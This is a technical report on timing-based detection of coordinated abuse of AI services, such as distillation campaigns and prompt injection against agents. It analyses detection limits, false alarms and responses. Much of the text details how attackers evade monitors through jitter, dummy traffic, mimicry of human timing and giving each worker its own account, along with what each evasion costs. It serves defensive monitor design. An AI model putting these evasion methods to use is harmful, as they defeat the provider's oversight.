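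An analyst can estimate how many matches the timers alone produce by shifting one agent's stream by a whole number of heartbeats, just as a shift by whole days preserves office hours. The shifted copy keeps the accidental alignment, so unrelated agents with matching timers no longer look linked. But accounts in a campaign that runs them all from one timer would also look unlinked. To detect the campaign, the monitor would need a match that the timer cannot explain, such as accounts that repeatedly choose the same obscure posts or fall silent on several sites on the same day.

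## How do attackers hide their timing, and what does it cost them?

Attackers can hide their timing by slowing down, adding random delays, imitating normal traffic, or removing the link between their accounts. Each change removes some of the evidence, but it also takes more time, reduces throughput or requires extra accounts. These burdens matter because a monitor can rarely make evasion impossible. In *Detecting Stepping Stones*, Zhang and Paxson accept that diligent attackers can generally escape detection, and aim to make escape "painfully difficult".

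| Change | What it hides | What remains | What the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | Bursts | Total volume, and accounts that still act together | Time |
| Adding jitter | Exact coincidences and regular gaps | Coincidences in longer windows, and the order in which accounts act | Delay and throughput |
| Imitating normal traffic | Unusual gaps and hours | Content | Dummy traffic, or most of the throughput |
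| Removing the link between accounts | Synchrony and turn-taking | Content, payment details and network addresses | More workers and accounts, if quotas are tight |

### Slowing down

An attack that adds only a few requests to an account's normal traffic looks like ordinary variation. If an account sends λ requests an hour at random, its total over T hours typically varies by √(λT), so an attacker can add roughly that many without standing out. According to *Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels* (2016), if the number of extra packets grows faster than √(λT), a monitor can make its chance of missing them arbitrarily small by watching for long enough.

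Attackers can hide extra requests in an account's normal variation by spreading them out, but this is slow because the variation grows only with the square root of the number of requests. Suppose an account normally sends ten requests an hour. Over 100 hours it sends about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32, so 30 extra requests are within one standard deviation. To hide ten times as many extra requests equally well, the attacker needs a hundred times as long, which is 10,000 hours, or almost fourteen months.

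Slowing down still lets an attacker do more before an alarm. When the increase in an account's request rate is small, the time CUSUM takes to detect it is inversely proportional to the square of the increase. An attacker who halves the number of extra requests per hour therefore has about four times as long before detection and gets about twice as many extra requests through.

Attackers can finish sooner by spreading requests across many slow accounts than by using one. A hundred such accounts can send 3,000 extra requests in 100 hours if the monitor judges each one alone. But slowing down doesn't stop a monitor from linking accounts that act in sync. Synchrony also gave away the slow SSH botnet that tried usernames in order.

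These figures are based on the assumption that the monitor has each account's true normal rate and that normal traffic is a Poisson process. Real traffic is burstier, which makes attacks easier to hide.

### Jitter and the choice of window

Adding a random delay, or jitter, to each request hides exact coincidences, but if the delay has an upper limit, requests scheduled for the same moment still occur close together. Suppose one program schedules requests from two accounts for the same moments, once a minute on average, and delays each request by its own random amount of up to 30 seconds. A monitor counts each account's requests in windows of equal length and calculates the correlation between the two sets of counts. The correlation would be 1 for any window length without jitter, but with jitter it equals the chance that both requests of a pair fall in the same window.

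| Window | Windows in an hour | Correlation with jitter | Standard deviations above chance after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 720 | 0.16 | 4.2 |
| 30 seconds | 120 | 0.67 | 7.3 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 0.97 | 3.2 |

The correlation nearly disappears in 5-second windows and is almost perfect in 5-minute windows. But an hour has only twelve 5-minute windows, and twelve pairs of numbers can easily correlate by chance. The evidence is strongest when the window is about as long as the jitter. Defenders don't know how much jitter the attacker uses, so they have to try several window lengths and correct for the extra comparisons. Longer windows also pick up correlation caused by shared office hours and reactions to the same news, so the choice of surrogate data matters more.

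The jitter still helps the attacker. Without it, a monitor using 5-second windows would reach 27 standard deviations of evidence after an hour. Evidence grows with the square root of observation time, so a monitor using 30-second windows would need almost fourteen hours to reach the same level.

Donoho, Flesia and colleagues (2002), in *Multiscale Stepping-Stone Detection*, studied this problem for intruders who relay their commands through hijacked computers. An intruder typing commands has to see the result of one before choosing the next, and so will tolerate only a limited delay. However the intruder changes the packets' timing within that limit, the incoming and outgoing connections stay correlated over periods much longer than the delay. Kuo and Huang (2008), in *An Algorithm to Detect Stepping-Stones in the Presence of Chaff Packets*, point out that this work left open how often unrelated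 connections would also match.

Human attackers can add only as much delay as they have the patience for. An AI agent carrying out the intrusion may be able to wait minutes for each reply, so a monitor would need correspondingly longer records.

### How much data a monitor needs

In 2004, Avrim Blum, Dawn Song and Shobha Venkataraman answered the question about false matches for connections without dummy traffic. *Detecting Encrypted Interactive Stepping-Stone Connections*, by He and Tong, states the 2004 result and improves on it. Both methods assume that a relay delays each packet by no more than a fixed time, and that the intruder sends at most p packets within that time.

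The detector keeps a running difference, adding 1 for each packet that enters the suspected relay and subtracting 1 for each packet that leaves. If the outgoing connection is a copy of the incoming one, the two counts over any period differ only by the packets still in transit, which never number more than p. If the connections are unrelated Poisson streams, the difference is a random walk and eventually exceeds p.

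Suppose that p is 4. A random walk with equal chances of going up or down takes 25 packets on average to get five steps from its starting point. At least half of all unrelated pairs therefore get that far within 50 packets. If a pair doesn't, the detector starts a new count with the next 50. An unrelated pair has at most a 1 in 2 chance of surviving each count, and so less than a 1 in a million chance of surviving twenty. In general, the number of packets needed to keep the chance of a false alarm below δ is

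packets = 2(p + 1)² · log₂(1/δ)

For p = 4 and a chance of one in a million, this gives about 1,000 packets. If the intruder tolerates twice the delay, p is 8 and the number rises to about 3,200.

He and Tong's version records the highest and lowest values of the difference over the whole stream, without restarting the count, and rules out a relay once they are more than p apart. For p = 4, their formula guarantees the same one-in-a-million error rate after 122 packets. Under the assumptions, neither method misses a relay, however the intruder varies the delays, so jitter with a known limit can only postpone detection.

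### Dummy traffic

Dummy packets, called chaff, break that guarantee. With p = 4, five extra packets on one side of the relay are enough to push the difference past the limit and make the connections look unrelated.

Even an accidental delay can have this effect. In one of Kuo and Huang's recordings, nearly every packet left the relay within 0.1 seconds, but a network fault made the 72nd appear to take 14 seconds. A detector that allowed for 14 seconds would also have matched an unrelated connection. Kuo and Huang therefore let a share of the packets go unmatched. With a limit of 0.1 seconds, 1% of the relay's packets had no match, compared with 98% and 99% for two unrelated connections.

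That leaves a wide margin for network faults, but an intruder can use it up by adding dummy packets. If the intruder adds as many dummies as real packets to the incoming connection, the detector must accept up to 50% unmatched packets to be certain of catching the relay, and busy unrelated connections may match that well by chance. Blum and colleagues also calculated how much dummy traffic an intruder would need to escape a modified version of their detector. According to Kuo and Huang, their methods couldn't handle large numbers of packets that the intruder had both delayed and mixed with dummies.

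There is also a point beyond which no detector can succeed. *Detection of information flows* shows that once the share of dummy traffic passes a threshold, an attacker can schedule the packets so that the two connections look exactly like independent traffic. For two Poisson streams that each average λ packets a second, with a maximum delay of Δ seconds, the threshold is

dummy share = 1 / (1 + λΔ)

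An attacker who can tolerate longer delays needs fewer dummy packets for the same concealment. At one packet a second, half of the packets have to be dummies if the maximum delay is one second, 9% if it is ten seconds, and 91% if it is a tenth of a second. *The Embedding Capacity of Information Flows Under Renewal Traffic* (2011) extends the analysis from Poisson processes to any streams whose gaps between packets are independent of one another.

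A chain of relays conceals an intruder's location but makes it harder to hide the connection between the relays. He, Venkitasubramaniam and Tong (2006), in *Packet scheduling against stepping-stone attacks with chaff*, find that if every computer in the chain sends its packets as a Poisson process, the share of real attack packets falls exponentially with the length of the chain.

In practice, detectors fail well before these theoretical limits. *Evading stepping stone detection with enough chaff* tested eight leading methods on a large simulated dataset. Several did worse than their designers had claimed even when the attacker did not try to hide, and none was reliable against suitable dummy traffic. According to Lantern's summary of *Tracing the Chain* (2026), modest jitter also makes a newer deep-learning detector much less accurate, although padding the packets to disguise their size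 hardly affects it. Donoho and colleagues' result implies that the link remains at longer timescales, so a detector has to look for it there.

An attacker who targets an AI model has to pay for dummy requests, which also use up each account's quota. Proxy services that mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers didn't have this problem, because someone else paid for the requests that served as cover.

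### Imitating normal traffic

An attacker can also study what a detector treats as normal and make the attack fit. In 2002, David Wagner and Paolo Soto examined such mimicry attacks against detectors that monitored the order of a program's calls to the operating system. These detectors raised an alarm at any short sequence of calls that hadn't occurred in normal use. Wagner and Soto showed that an attack could still work, though with more steps, if the attacker inserted harmless calls between the harmful ones until every short sequence matched one from normal use.

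Those detectors ignored timing, but the same idea applies to gaps between requests. An attacker can copy the gaps of real users, including their pauses and overnight breaks. The monitor could then compare any statistic of an account's timing, such as its coefficient of variation or burst sizes, with the normal range and find nothing unusual.

*Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels* describes a theoretical case in which someone controls when existing packets leave but can't add any. That person can encode a secret message in the gaps between packets while the stream remains a Poisson process. Changing the timing of existing packets hides far more information than adding packets, because the amount grows in proportion to the traffic rather than to its square root. But this requires knowing the exact distribution of normal packet timing, and an outsider seldom knows what a firm's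 normal agent traffic looks like.

Copying human timing also greatly slows an attacker who needs volume, because people spend most of their time not sending requests. In one of Khilar's simulations, workers that paused between requests like real users with light accounts kept only 11 to 15% of the throughput of a campaign that didn't hide. Matching that campaign's throughput would take seven to nine times as many workers, each with its own account.

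### When no timing test can work

Khilar proves that a campaign can remove every link between its accounts. Suppose each worker uses only its own account. The provider sees a set of accounts, each sending one request after another. Unrelated customers who each run a batch job on a single account produce the same kind of log. A timing test uses only the log, so it can't distinguish the two cases, even with a longer log or a better statistic. If it wrongly flags at most one in a thousand groups of such customers, it also flags at most one in a thousand such campaigns.

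The same holds for a campaign that sends requests at random times on randomly chosen accounts, without waiting for answers. Each account's requests then form an independent Poisson stream. Khilar also tried an active test, which delays some answers to see which accounts react. This test also fails against such a campaign, because no account's requests depend on another's answers.

This result depends on two conditions that a real campaign might not meet. First, the accounts must be independent. A campaign that starts all its workers in the same minute, or stops them all on the same day, is still detectable. Second, some honest customers must behave the same way as the workers. On a service where nobody legitimately runs batch jobs around the clock, a busy worker on its own account would stand out even if nothing linked it to the others.

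If accounts have quotas, an attacker who sends requests at random moments has to keep the average rate below the quota, because random requests sometimes bunch together and any excess would be refused. To stay two standard deviations below a quota of 60 requests a minute, the attacker gives up 26% of it. The loss falls to 9% at 500 a minute and 3.7% at 3,000, so the attacker loses little capacity by using this disguise when quotas are generous.

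### Escaping a content monitor as well

A campaign usually has to avoid content monitors too, and this can force it to leave traces in its timing. Khilar's trade-off theorem starts from a monitor for which v requests from one account add up to about ε√v standard deviations of evidence. To keep every account below an alarm threshold z, a campaign of n requests needs at least

accounts = n · ε² / z²

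If an attacker has only K workers, at most K accounts can receive a worker's first request. Every other account gets its first request from a worker that moved there from another account, so the number of moves is at least the number of accounts minus K. If the workers run in a closed loop, each move leaves a trace in the log.

With ε = 0.1, a threshold of 3 and a million requests, the campaign needs 1,112 accounts. If it has 100 workers, they have to move to new accounts a total of at least 1,012 times. To avoid any moves, the campaign would have to run 1,112 workers at once, each with its own account.

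The theorem guarantees that the moves happen, but not that a monitor will notice them. A worker that uses up one account and never returns to it leaves a single trace, and a busy site produces many similar traces by chance. One computer can also run thousands of workers, so they are scarce only if something else limits them, such as a provider's cap on simultaneous requests, the need for a separate network address for each worker, or accounts that have to keep a human pace. The proxy service that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once shows that some attackers have the resources to avoid these limits.

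A campaign that rewrites its prompts to look ordinary may lose more quality than speed. In an earlier experiment that Khilar cites, a small model trained on 3,000 answers to standard maths problems improved by 10.4 points on a maths test. When a language model had rewritten the problems in the style of ordinary users, the content monitor caught almost none of the campaigns, but the improvement was only 4.4 points.

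### An attacker who knows every detector

Khilar first measured the effect of jitter on a live server, using eight workers and a shared counter that went through 20 accounts in order. Delays of up to 15 seconds cut each worker's throughput by 72%. The accounts' turn-taking fell from 20 standard deviations to 4, but the wave that moves through the list of accounts fell only from 36.4 to 24.5. Delays change when requests go out, but the counter still goes through the accounts in the same order. When Khilar tripled the number of workers to recover most of the lost throughput, the turn-taking disappeared and the wave became slightly clearer.

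The active test was much easier to defeat. Two seconds of jitter hid the accounts' reaction to delayed answers in a 36-minute run.

Khilar then simulated an attacker who knows all the detectors and can choose how to assign requests to accounts. Khilar added traffic from the attacker's 40 accounts to one of the production hours from Chutes, which had 3,069 real accounts. An attack counted as an escape only if the classifier found nothing, no statistic was more than three standard deviations from normal in the direction that would raise an alarm, and a search starting from a fifth of the attacker's accounts had an AUC below 0.7 for finding the others.

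The table shows throughput as a share of what a plain shared counter achieves with the same workers and quota. The loose quota allows 15 requests a minute per account and the tight one allows three.

| Method | 8 workers, loose quota | 8 workers, tight quota | 40 workers, tight quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter with up to 30 seconds of jitter | 49%, caught | 51%, caught | 65%, caught |
| Random account for each request | 97%, caught | 89%, caught | 97%, caught |
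| One account per worker | 98%, escaped | 61%, escaped | 83%, escaped |
| One account per worker, with human pauses | 11%, escaped | 12%, escaped | 15%, escaped |
| Random times and accounts, without waiting (fastest that escaped) | 50%, escaped | 50%, escaped | 66%, escaped |

The classifier caught the shared counter at every level of jitter, so the delays only slowed the attacker down. Giving each worker its own account always evaded the classifier, and with a loose quota it reduced throughput very little. The loss was large when quotas were tight and workers scarce, because eight workers could use the quotas of only eight accounts, while a rotating campaign could move on to the other 32. On a second production hour, the same method kept 106%, 55% and 87% of the throughput in the three situations. The best escape under a tight quota with few workers therefore kept 55 to 61%.

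The human-like pauses did not help the attacker in this test, because workers with their own accounts had already evaded detection without them. The pauses would help only against a monitor that also checks whether each account acts at a human pace.

The simulated attacker could choose only from methods that Khilar had thought of. A real attacker might find a faster one, so 55 to 61% is better read as the minimum share of its speed that a well-informed attacker can keep. An attacker who can get more accounts and run more workers can also recover the lost speed, but then pays for the accounts instead.

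Finding the rest of a campaign from a few known accounts was the most useful application of timing and the easiest to disrupt. Two seconds of jitter lowered the AUC for the shared counter from at least 0.91 to 0.69. When a campaign chose accounts at random and had as many workers as accounts, the AUC was 0.47, no better than guessing. The method works mainly against attackers who use ordinary software and don't try to hide their timing. Khilar believes such attackers ran the documented campaigns.

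### Attacks that need neither speed nor volume

All these drawbacks affect attackers who have to send many requests or send them quickly. Distillation is the clearest case, since a laboratory needs millions of answers and presumably wants them before the model is out of date. Losing 40% of the throughput would stretch a 20-day campaign to more than a month, a delay that matters but is hardly prohibitive.

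Fake product reviews can work without being posted quickly, as long as there are enough of them. An attacker who wants sixty reviews to mention a discount site can post one every three days for six months. This removes the burst, and an agent that reads the reviews afterwards will find the same apparent consensus. However, the attacker has to wait half a year for the full effect, which may be too long for someone promoting a short-lived site.

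The supposed engineer in CSTM-Bench needs only six sessions to carry out a theft. Leaving a week between sessions would stretch the theft to a little over a month and leave too few events to test for regularity or synchrony.

An attacker with one good injection loses almost nothing by spreading out attempts. Suppose that each attempt has a 20% chance of working and that the attempts are independent. An attacker who tries once a week for up to ten weeks then has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first attempt works, there is no pattern to hide. Waiting is somewhat risky, because the firm may update its model, change the stolen password or delete the page that contains the instruction. But the firm's other security measures create that risk whether or not anyone monitors timing.

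Slowing down doesn't help when an attack depends on timing itself. An attacker who delays a tool's results to change the order in which an agent reads them has to do so when the agent is making its decision. Spreading such attacks over months would make a lasting change in the order harder to notice, but each attack would still leave a late result in the log.

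## How much should a timing alarm count, and what should a monitor do with it?

A timing alarm should usually lead to a closer look and almost never, by itself, to a ban. Bursts and synchrony are common in honest AI traffic and attack campaigns are rare, so even a good detector will mostly flag honest customers. A second, independent sign of attack can make an attack the more likely explanation.

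### Harmless bursts in AI traffic

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, analysed 11.7 million requests from two weeks on a large platform for general-purpose agents. Software, rather than a person, started 35.8% of the tasks. Of the tasks that repeated an earlier job, 88.3% belonged to jobs that typically ran at least every half hour. A monitor that treats scheduled activity as suspicious would flag much of this platform's normal work.

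Bulk submission is another common cause. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 3.54 billion requests to twelve models on Alibaba's cloud and found that a few large clients caused most of the bursts, while most clients were steady. Traffic to the largest general-purpose model was bursty throughout Monday and Tuesday but steady by Thursday. A role-playing model, which mostly serves people chatting, had no such bursts on the day the study examined.

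Even ordinary hours contain sharp peaks. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.48 billion requests to a global marketplace for models. The busiest 5% of seconds carried about 9.5% of an hour's requests for the steadiest type of model, and up to 15 to 18% for small models at some hours. Zhang, Huang and colleagues also warn that a new model or a change in availability can quickly redirect traffic and cause a surge.

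Attackers react to launches too. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Honest customers also try new models on the first day, so a sudden switch by many accounts is weak evidence of a campaign.

Some patterns remain ambiguous even to people who have the full log. Nixon and colleagues show a month of traffic to one popular model on Chutes in which many users became active within the same period and sent requests at similar times. They suggest that related accounts may have been spreading traffic to stay under the platform's limits, which could be part of an attack campaign or just a customer avoiding a quota.

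| Harmless cause | What the log shows | What helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled jobs | Regular gaps, and accounts that start in the same minute | Each account has kept its schedule for weeks |
| Retries after an outage | A surge when the service returns | Accounts with nothing else in common surge too |
| Launch of a model or product | Many accounts change models on one day | The change affects customers across the whole site |
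| Batch evaluation | Accounts with equal request counts that are busy together | The same questions go to different models |
| One company's queue spread over several keys | Keys that take turns | The keys share a billing organisation |

### What a single alarm is worth

Suppose one in every 1,000 groups of accounts is a campaign, and a timing detector catches 90% of campaigns and wrongly flags 1% of honest groups. Among 100,000 groups, the detector catches 90 of the 100 campaigns and also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest groups. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms are correct, a precision of about 8%.

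Catching every campaign would raise precision to only 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. The false alarm rate matters more because honest groups far outnumber campaigns.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through a similar case for a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Treating every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are correct. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the figure falls to 58%. But if it catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of its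 alarms are correct.

People who receive many false alarms soon adapt to them. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a longer version that Axelsson published in 2000, cites studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggest that most operators lose faith in a warning device well before half of its alarms are false. At the time, no one had run such experiments with intrusion alarms. The paper also repeats an old piece of security advice, that a burglar should try to get past an alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. An attacker on an AI service could likewise start a campaign on the day of a major launch, when staff would expect false alarms.

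More than two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that researchers still lacked a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be. It recommends studying false alarms as closely as correct ones. Studying false timing alarms this way would show a provider which of the harmless causes above to rule out first.

### Adding a second signal

A monitor can combine pieces of evidence by multiplying odds:

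odds after a signal = odds before × (chance of the signal in a campaign / chance of the signal in an honest group)

In the example, the odds that a group is a campaign start at 1 to 999. The timing alarm is 90 times as likely for a campaign as for an honest group, so it raises the odds to 90 to 999. Suppose the monitor also finds a suspicious pattern in the content of the requests that is 30 times as likely in a campaign as in an honest group. The odds become 2,700 to 999, or a probability of about 73%.

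That calculation requires the two signals to be independent among campaigns and among honest groups. If they are, and the content signal occurs in 60% of campaigns and 2% of honest groups, then 54 of the 90 campaigns that the timing detector caught also show the content signal, along with 20 of the 999 honest groups. But the honest groups that set off a timing alarm are often companies running batch jobs, which also send thousands of similar prompts. If 20% of these honest groups show the content signal, 200 of them show both signals and the precision is only 21%. If the content signal is as common among them as among campaigns, the precision stays at 8%.

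To check for this, a provider should measure how often the content signal occurs among honest groups that have already set off the timing alarm. The signal's frequency among all customers can be badly misleading. The two signals also have a small direct link because, as Khilar notes, the time an answer takes depends partly on its content.

Requiring both signals also misses more attacks. In the independent case, requiring both finds 54 campaigns, while timing alone finds 90. Khilar describes a campaign that sends real users' prompts, selected to favour a useful topic. A content monitor with a false alarm rate of about 2% caught such campaigns only 4% of the time. Timing could still expose one if the campaign used a shared counter to cycle through its accounts. A monitor that required both signals would miss nearly all such campaigns, although they are less useful to the attacker. A small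 model trained on the answers improved by only 2.2 points on a maths test, about a fifth of the gain from an undisguised campaign.

### Honest customers who share accounts

The 1% false alarm rate in the example covers mistakes, such as linking unrelated accounts. A timing detector also raises alarms about accounts that do share software but belong to an honest customer. Longer observation reduces the mistakes but not the alarms about honest customers, because it only makes the link between their accounts clearer.

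Khilar estimates the effect with a simple formula. If c campaigns and b honest shared pools are active, and the detector finds all of them, then

precision = c / (c + b)

Precision is 50% with one honest pool for every campaign, 9% with ten, and 1% with a hundred. An analyst has to review 1 + b/c groups to find each campaign, where b/c is the number of honest pools per campaign.

A provider can keep b low by first removing accounts it already knows are linked, such as keys under one billing organisation. This leaves resellers, teams that share logins, and services that pool many customers. The three hours of Chutes traffic give a first idea of how common these are. Each hour had between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts, including one real group that rotated through its accounts. Besides the two relays, Khilar found a group of twelve accounts that each completed about 1,200 requests, spread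 over ten models.

Nobody outside those groups knows whether they were honest. If all were honest and such groups were just as common on a service with 100,000 active accounts, that service would have between 30 and 60 of them at a time. With one real campaign among them, precision would be about 2 or 3%. This is a rough projection from three hours of activity on an open platform, and Khilar expects fewer such groups where a provider ties accounts to verified identities.

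Unrelated users caused far fewer problems in Khilar's live tests, where the search for rings selected none of the simulated users in 2,000 checks. When an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n, so the rate of wrongly selecting a user was probably below 0.15%. But real customers behave less predictably than simulated ones.

### Calibrating on real traffic

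False alarm rates measured on artificial data can be much too low. On WildChat, Khilar compared real groups of users with surrogate copies that shifted each user's activity in time by a random amount. Results that should have occurred in 0.2% of unrelated groups occurred 2.3 times as often. A provider that tested 100,000 groups at that level would expect 200 false alarms and get about 460. The start times were estimated, which may explain part of the excess. Khilar concludes that a site should set its thresholds using real past traffic, not reshuffled copies of it.

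An alarm threshold that works in one hour may fail in the next. In the Chutes tests, the classifier raised an alarm if the wave left by a shared counter was more than six standard deviations above the surrogates. Khilar predicted that at most 1% of random groups of real accounts would exceed this threshold. Among groups of busy accounts, 2.5% did in the first hour, none in the second and 4% in the third.

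Some of those alarms were partly right. In the first hour, every random group that exceeded the threshold contained several members of the real 46-account relay. In the third hour, the alarm went off for three of the ten groups with at least six members of the other relay, and for none of the twelve groups with no members. But it went off for four of the 97 groups with only one or two members, and the relay can hardly explain those four alarms.

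Learning what is normal from past traffic is difficult in general because that traffic may contain campaigns. If a provider raises its threshold until old traffic no longer sets off alarms, its detector may miss similar campaigns in the future. The provider should investigate the groups with the highest scores before treating them as normal.

Raising the threshold barely reduces detection when attackers make no effort to hide. Simulated shared counters scored between 42 and 46 on Chutes, so a threshold of 10 would still catch them. But when an attacker tried different dispatchers and up to 30 seconds of jitter, the lowest score for a shared counter was about 8.5, which a threshold of 10 would miss.

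Separate thresholds for different kinds of traffic should also help. Zhang and colleagues found that some types of model had more uneven traffic than others, and that the ranking hardly changed over the week. Xiang and colleagues found large day-to-day changes in a single model's traffic, so a threshold set on a quiet Thursday could produce many false alarms the following Monday.

### Delaying answers at random

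A provider can avoid much of this uncertainty by running an experiment. In Khilar's active test, the provider secretly decides at random, with even odds for each request, whether to delay the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds. A worker that waits for the complete answer before sending its next request will then send that request late, even if it uses another account. The provider compares how soon other accounts start requests when it delays an answer and when it doesn't.

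Suppose a provider observes ten answers and has delayed five of them. There are 252 ways to choose five answers out of ten. If the accounts are unrelated, requests on the other accounts would have started at the same times whichever five the provider had delayed, so all 252 choices are equally likely to fit the data best. The probability that the actual choice produces the largest difference by chance is therefore 1/252, or about 0.4%. With thousands of answers, a computer tries a random sample of reassignments instead of all of them, and the smallest possible p-value after B reassignments is 1/(B + 1).

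The p-value is exact because the provider tossed the coins itself. It requires no assumption about what normal traffic looks like, so bursts, office hours and outages cannot make it wrong. The provider must choose the suspects before it tosses the coins and, as with any other method, correct for the number of tests if it tests many groups.

The effect is small compared with normal variation, so the test needs many answers. If every worker moves to another account within a second, and unrelated requests on those accounts are equally common during that second, the average difference is 75 milliseconds. By Khilar's formula, the provider then needs about 470 answers for a result of four standard deviations.

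On the live server, the test linked the accounts in campaigns that switched accounts after every request, with scores of 13 to 17.6 standard deviations. None of the 50 groups of simulated users had a p-value below 0.01 in either of the first two runs. But the test also linked the legitimate company's keys, at 12.6 and 13.9 standard deviations. An exact p-value of 0.0005 therefore means that the reaction between the accounts would be very unlikely if they were unrelated, not that their owner is 99.95% likely to be an attacker.

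People reading an answer hardly notice the test, because the text is already on their screen when the provider delays the end of the response. A script that waits for the connection to close is delayed by the full 150 milliseconds. When half of all requests were delayed, the test added 76 milliseconds on average, and the median answer time on a busy server rose from 5.69 to 5.76 seconds. Khilar recommends testing only accounts already under suspicion.

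An attacker can notice the delay too. Pieces of an answer normally arrive about 25 milliseconds apart, so a 150-millisecond pause before the end reveals that the answer was delayed, and the attacker can subtract the delay before sending the next request. Spreading the delay over the whole answer made it almost impossible to tell whether any single answer had been delayed. An attacker with an undelayed sample for comparison could still detect the test after about 600 answers of each kind.

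But two seconds of jitter were enough to defeat the 36-minute test, so an attacker doesn't need to notice anything to evade it. The jitter reduced each worker's throughput by 25%, which an attacker could recover by adding workers. Khilar's formula suggests that the provider could still find the link in about 40 minutes by looking for reactions over a longer period after each answer. With 15 seconds of jitter, it would take 19 hours.

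### Agents act within seconds

A timing alarm usually comes too late to stop an injected instruction. In the traffic that Zheng and colleagues studied, an agent making a series of tool calls typically sent a new request to its model every 8 seconds. The median task lasted 21 seconds when a user started it and under 8 seconds when software did. Most injected instructions influence an agent's next step, so the agent may leak a private key within seconds of reading one.

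Timing methods are slower. The CUSUM monitor described earlier needed 90 seconds to detect a burst of requests 30 seconds apart. When a few accounts in a campaign are known, finding the others takes 10 to 20 minutes, and searching with no suspects takes an hour or more. Only about 1% of user-started tasks last longer than 24 minutes.

The comparison looks much better for distillation. Xiaomi's campaign sent 400,000 requests over 20 days, or about 280 in an average 20-minute period. A provider that took 20 minutes to link the accounts would miss less than a thousandth of the requests, and one that took a whole day could still prevent 95% of them.

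A slow alarm can still protect agents that the attacker has not yet reached if the firm searches their mailboxes or restricts their tools for an hour. To protect the first agent attacked, the firm needs a rule that applies before any alarm, such as having a human check every message that sends files outside the firm.

### Matching the response to the evidence

The same 8% probability can justify asking a customer a question and be far too low for closing an account. A response is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost, which happens when the probability of an attack is higher than

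cost to an honest customer / (cost to an honest customer + benefit if it is an attack)

The table applies this to four responses. The costs and benefits are invented units, and a real provider would have to estimate its own.

| Response | Cost if honest | Benefit if an attack | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the group on a list for review | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Ask for confirmation before risky actions | 2 | 50 | 4% |
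| Limit the rate of requests | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| Ban the accounts | 500 | 100 | 83% |

With these numbers, a timing alarm with a precision of 8% justifies a review or a request for confirmation. Adding the independent content signal raises the probability of an attack to 73%, which is enough for a rate limit but not for a ban.

The response also has to suit the attack. Asking the user for confirmation works against indirect injection, because the user is honest and can refuse to send a file. It is useless against distillation, where the user is the attacker. Rate limits slow down distillation but won't prevent a theft that takes a single tool call.

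Production agent systems already routinely pause for users to approve actions, and they can resume a session after a long wait. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined a day of traffic from three deployed applications, including a coding agent, and found that sessions spent far more time idle than working. The main drawback of asking for confirmation is that it takes up human attention. People who have to approve every second action will probably stop reading the requests, as Axelsson's operators stopped trusting their alarms.

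A rate limit can also produce new evidence, because a campaign that switches accounts when refused will start a request on another account almost immediately. However, legitimate programs also retry after a refusal, usually on the same account, so a limit can itself cause a burst.

A monitor can also wait before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, while ignoring signals makes a detector useless. It therefore proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. If a campaign lasts weeks, a provider can wait for a second alarm on another day. This would remove most chance coincidences, but not scheduled jobs and shared queues, which recur every day.

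### First alarm or follow-up

Khilar recommends using timing mainly to extend an investigation already begun for another reason, and advises against automatic enforcement. An earlier content test identified campaign accounts with a precision of 94 to 100%. Starting from such accounts largely avoids the base-rate problem, because the provider already knows that a campaign exists. Timing can also reveal accounts that the attacker bought or stole separately and that share no payment details or addresses with the known ones. Park and colleagues recommend the same order for linking sessions across agents.

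This approach repeats any mistake in the first alarm. If a content filter wrongly flags one of an honest company's keys, timing will find the company's other keys with near-perfect accuracy. That adds no evidence of harm, though it can look like confirmation. The approach also needs another detector to flag the campaign first, and a relay that forwards ordinary customers' requests may never set off a content alarm.

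That gap is the best argument for letting timing raise the first alarm. The search on Chutes found a real relay without any starting point, and a provider that followed up only content alarms would probably have missed it. With ten honest pools for each campaign, an analyst who spends half an hour on each group would need five and a half hours to find one campaign. That workload may also be acceptable if it stops the theft of millions of answers.

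However, searches without a starting point are slow and unreliable on a large service, and they miss an attacker who gives each worker its own account. A sensible compromise is to add a group to an analyst's list based on timing alone, but to require separate evidence of harm before restricting anyone. The length of that list depends mostly on b, which each provider can measure by reviewing a sample of its own alarms.

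### Privacy and wrongful accusation

Timing analysis can be less intrusive than reading messages, since it needs only account numbers and timestamps. But timestamps show when people work and sleep, and links between accounts can reveal who works with whom. A monitor that searches for campaigns has to examine everyone's activity, including the great majority who have done nothing suspicious. Limiting the search to accounts near a known campaign and deleting detailed timestamps after a few weeks would reduce this exposure, though deleting timestamps would also make slow campaigns harder to find.

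Removing names from a log only partly protects the people in it. The public Chutes data average about 190 requests per second, with times accurate to a microsecond. Someone who knew the exact second of three or four requests by one person could probably narrow the anonymous accounts down to a few candidates. Khilar did not try to identify anyone.

Wrongful bans are hard to count. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3% of appeals and 0.1% of all bans. Neither percentage is the true error rate, since most banned users never appealed, perhaps because they were guilty or because opening a new account was easier. The bans covered every kind of violation, and Anthropic does not report how many relied on timing.

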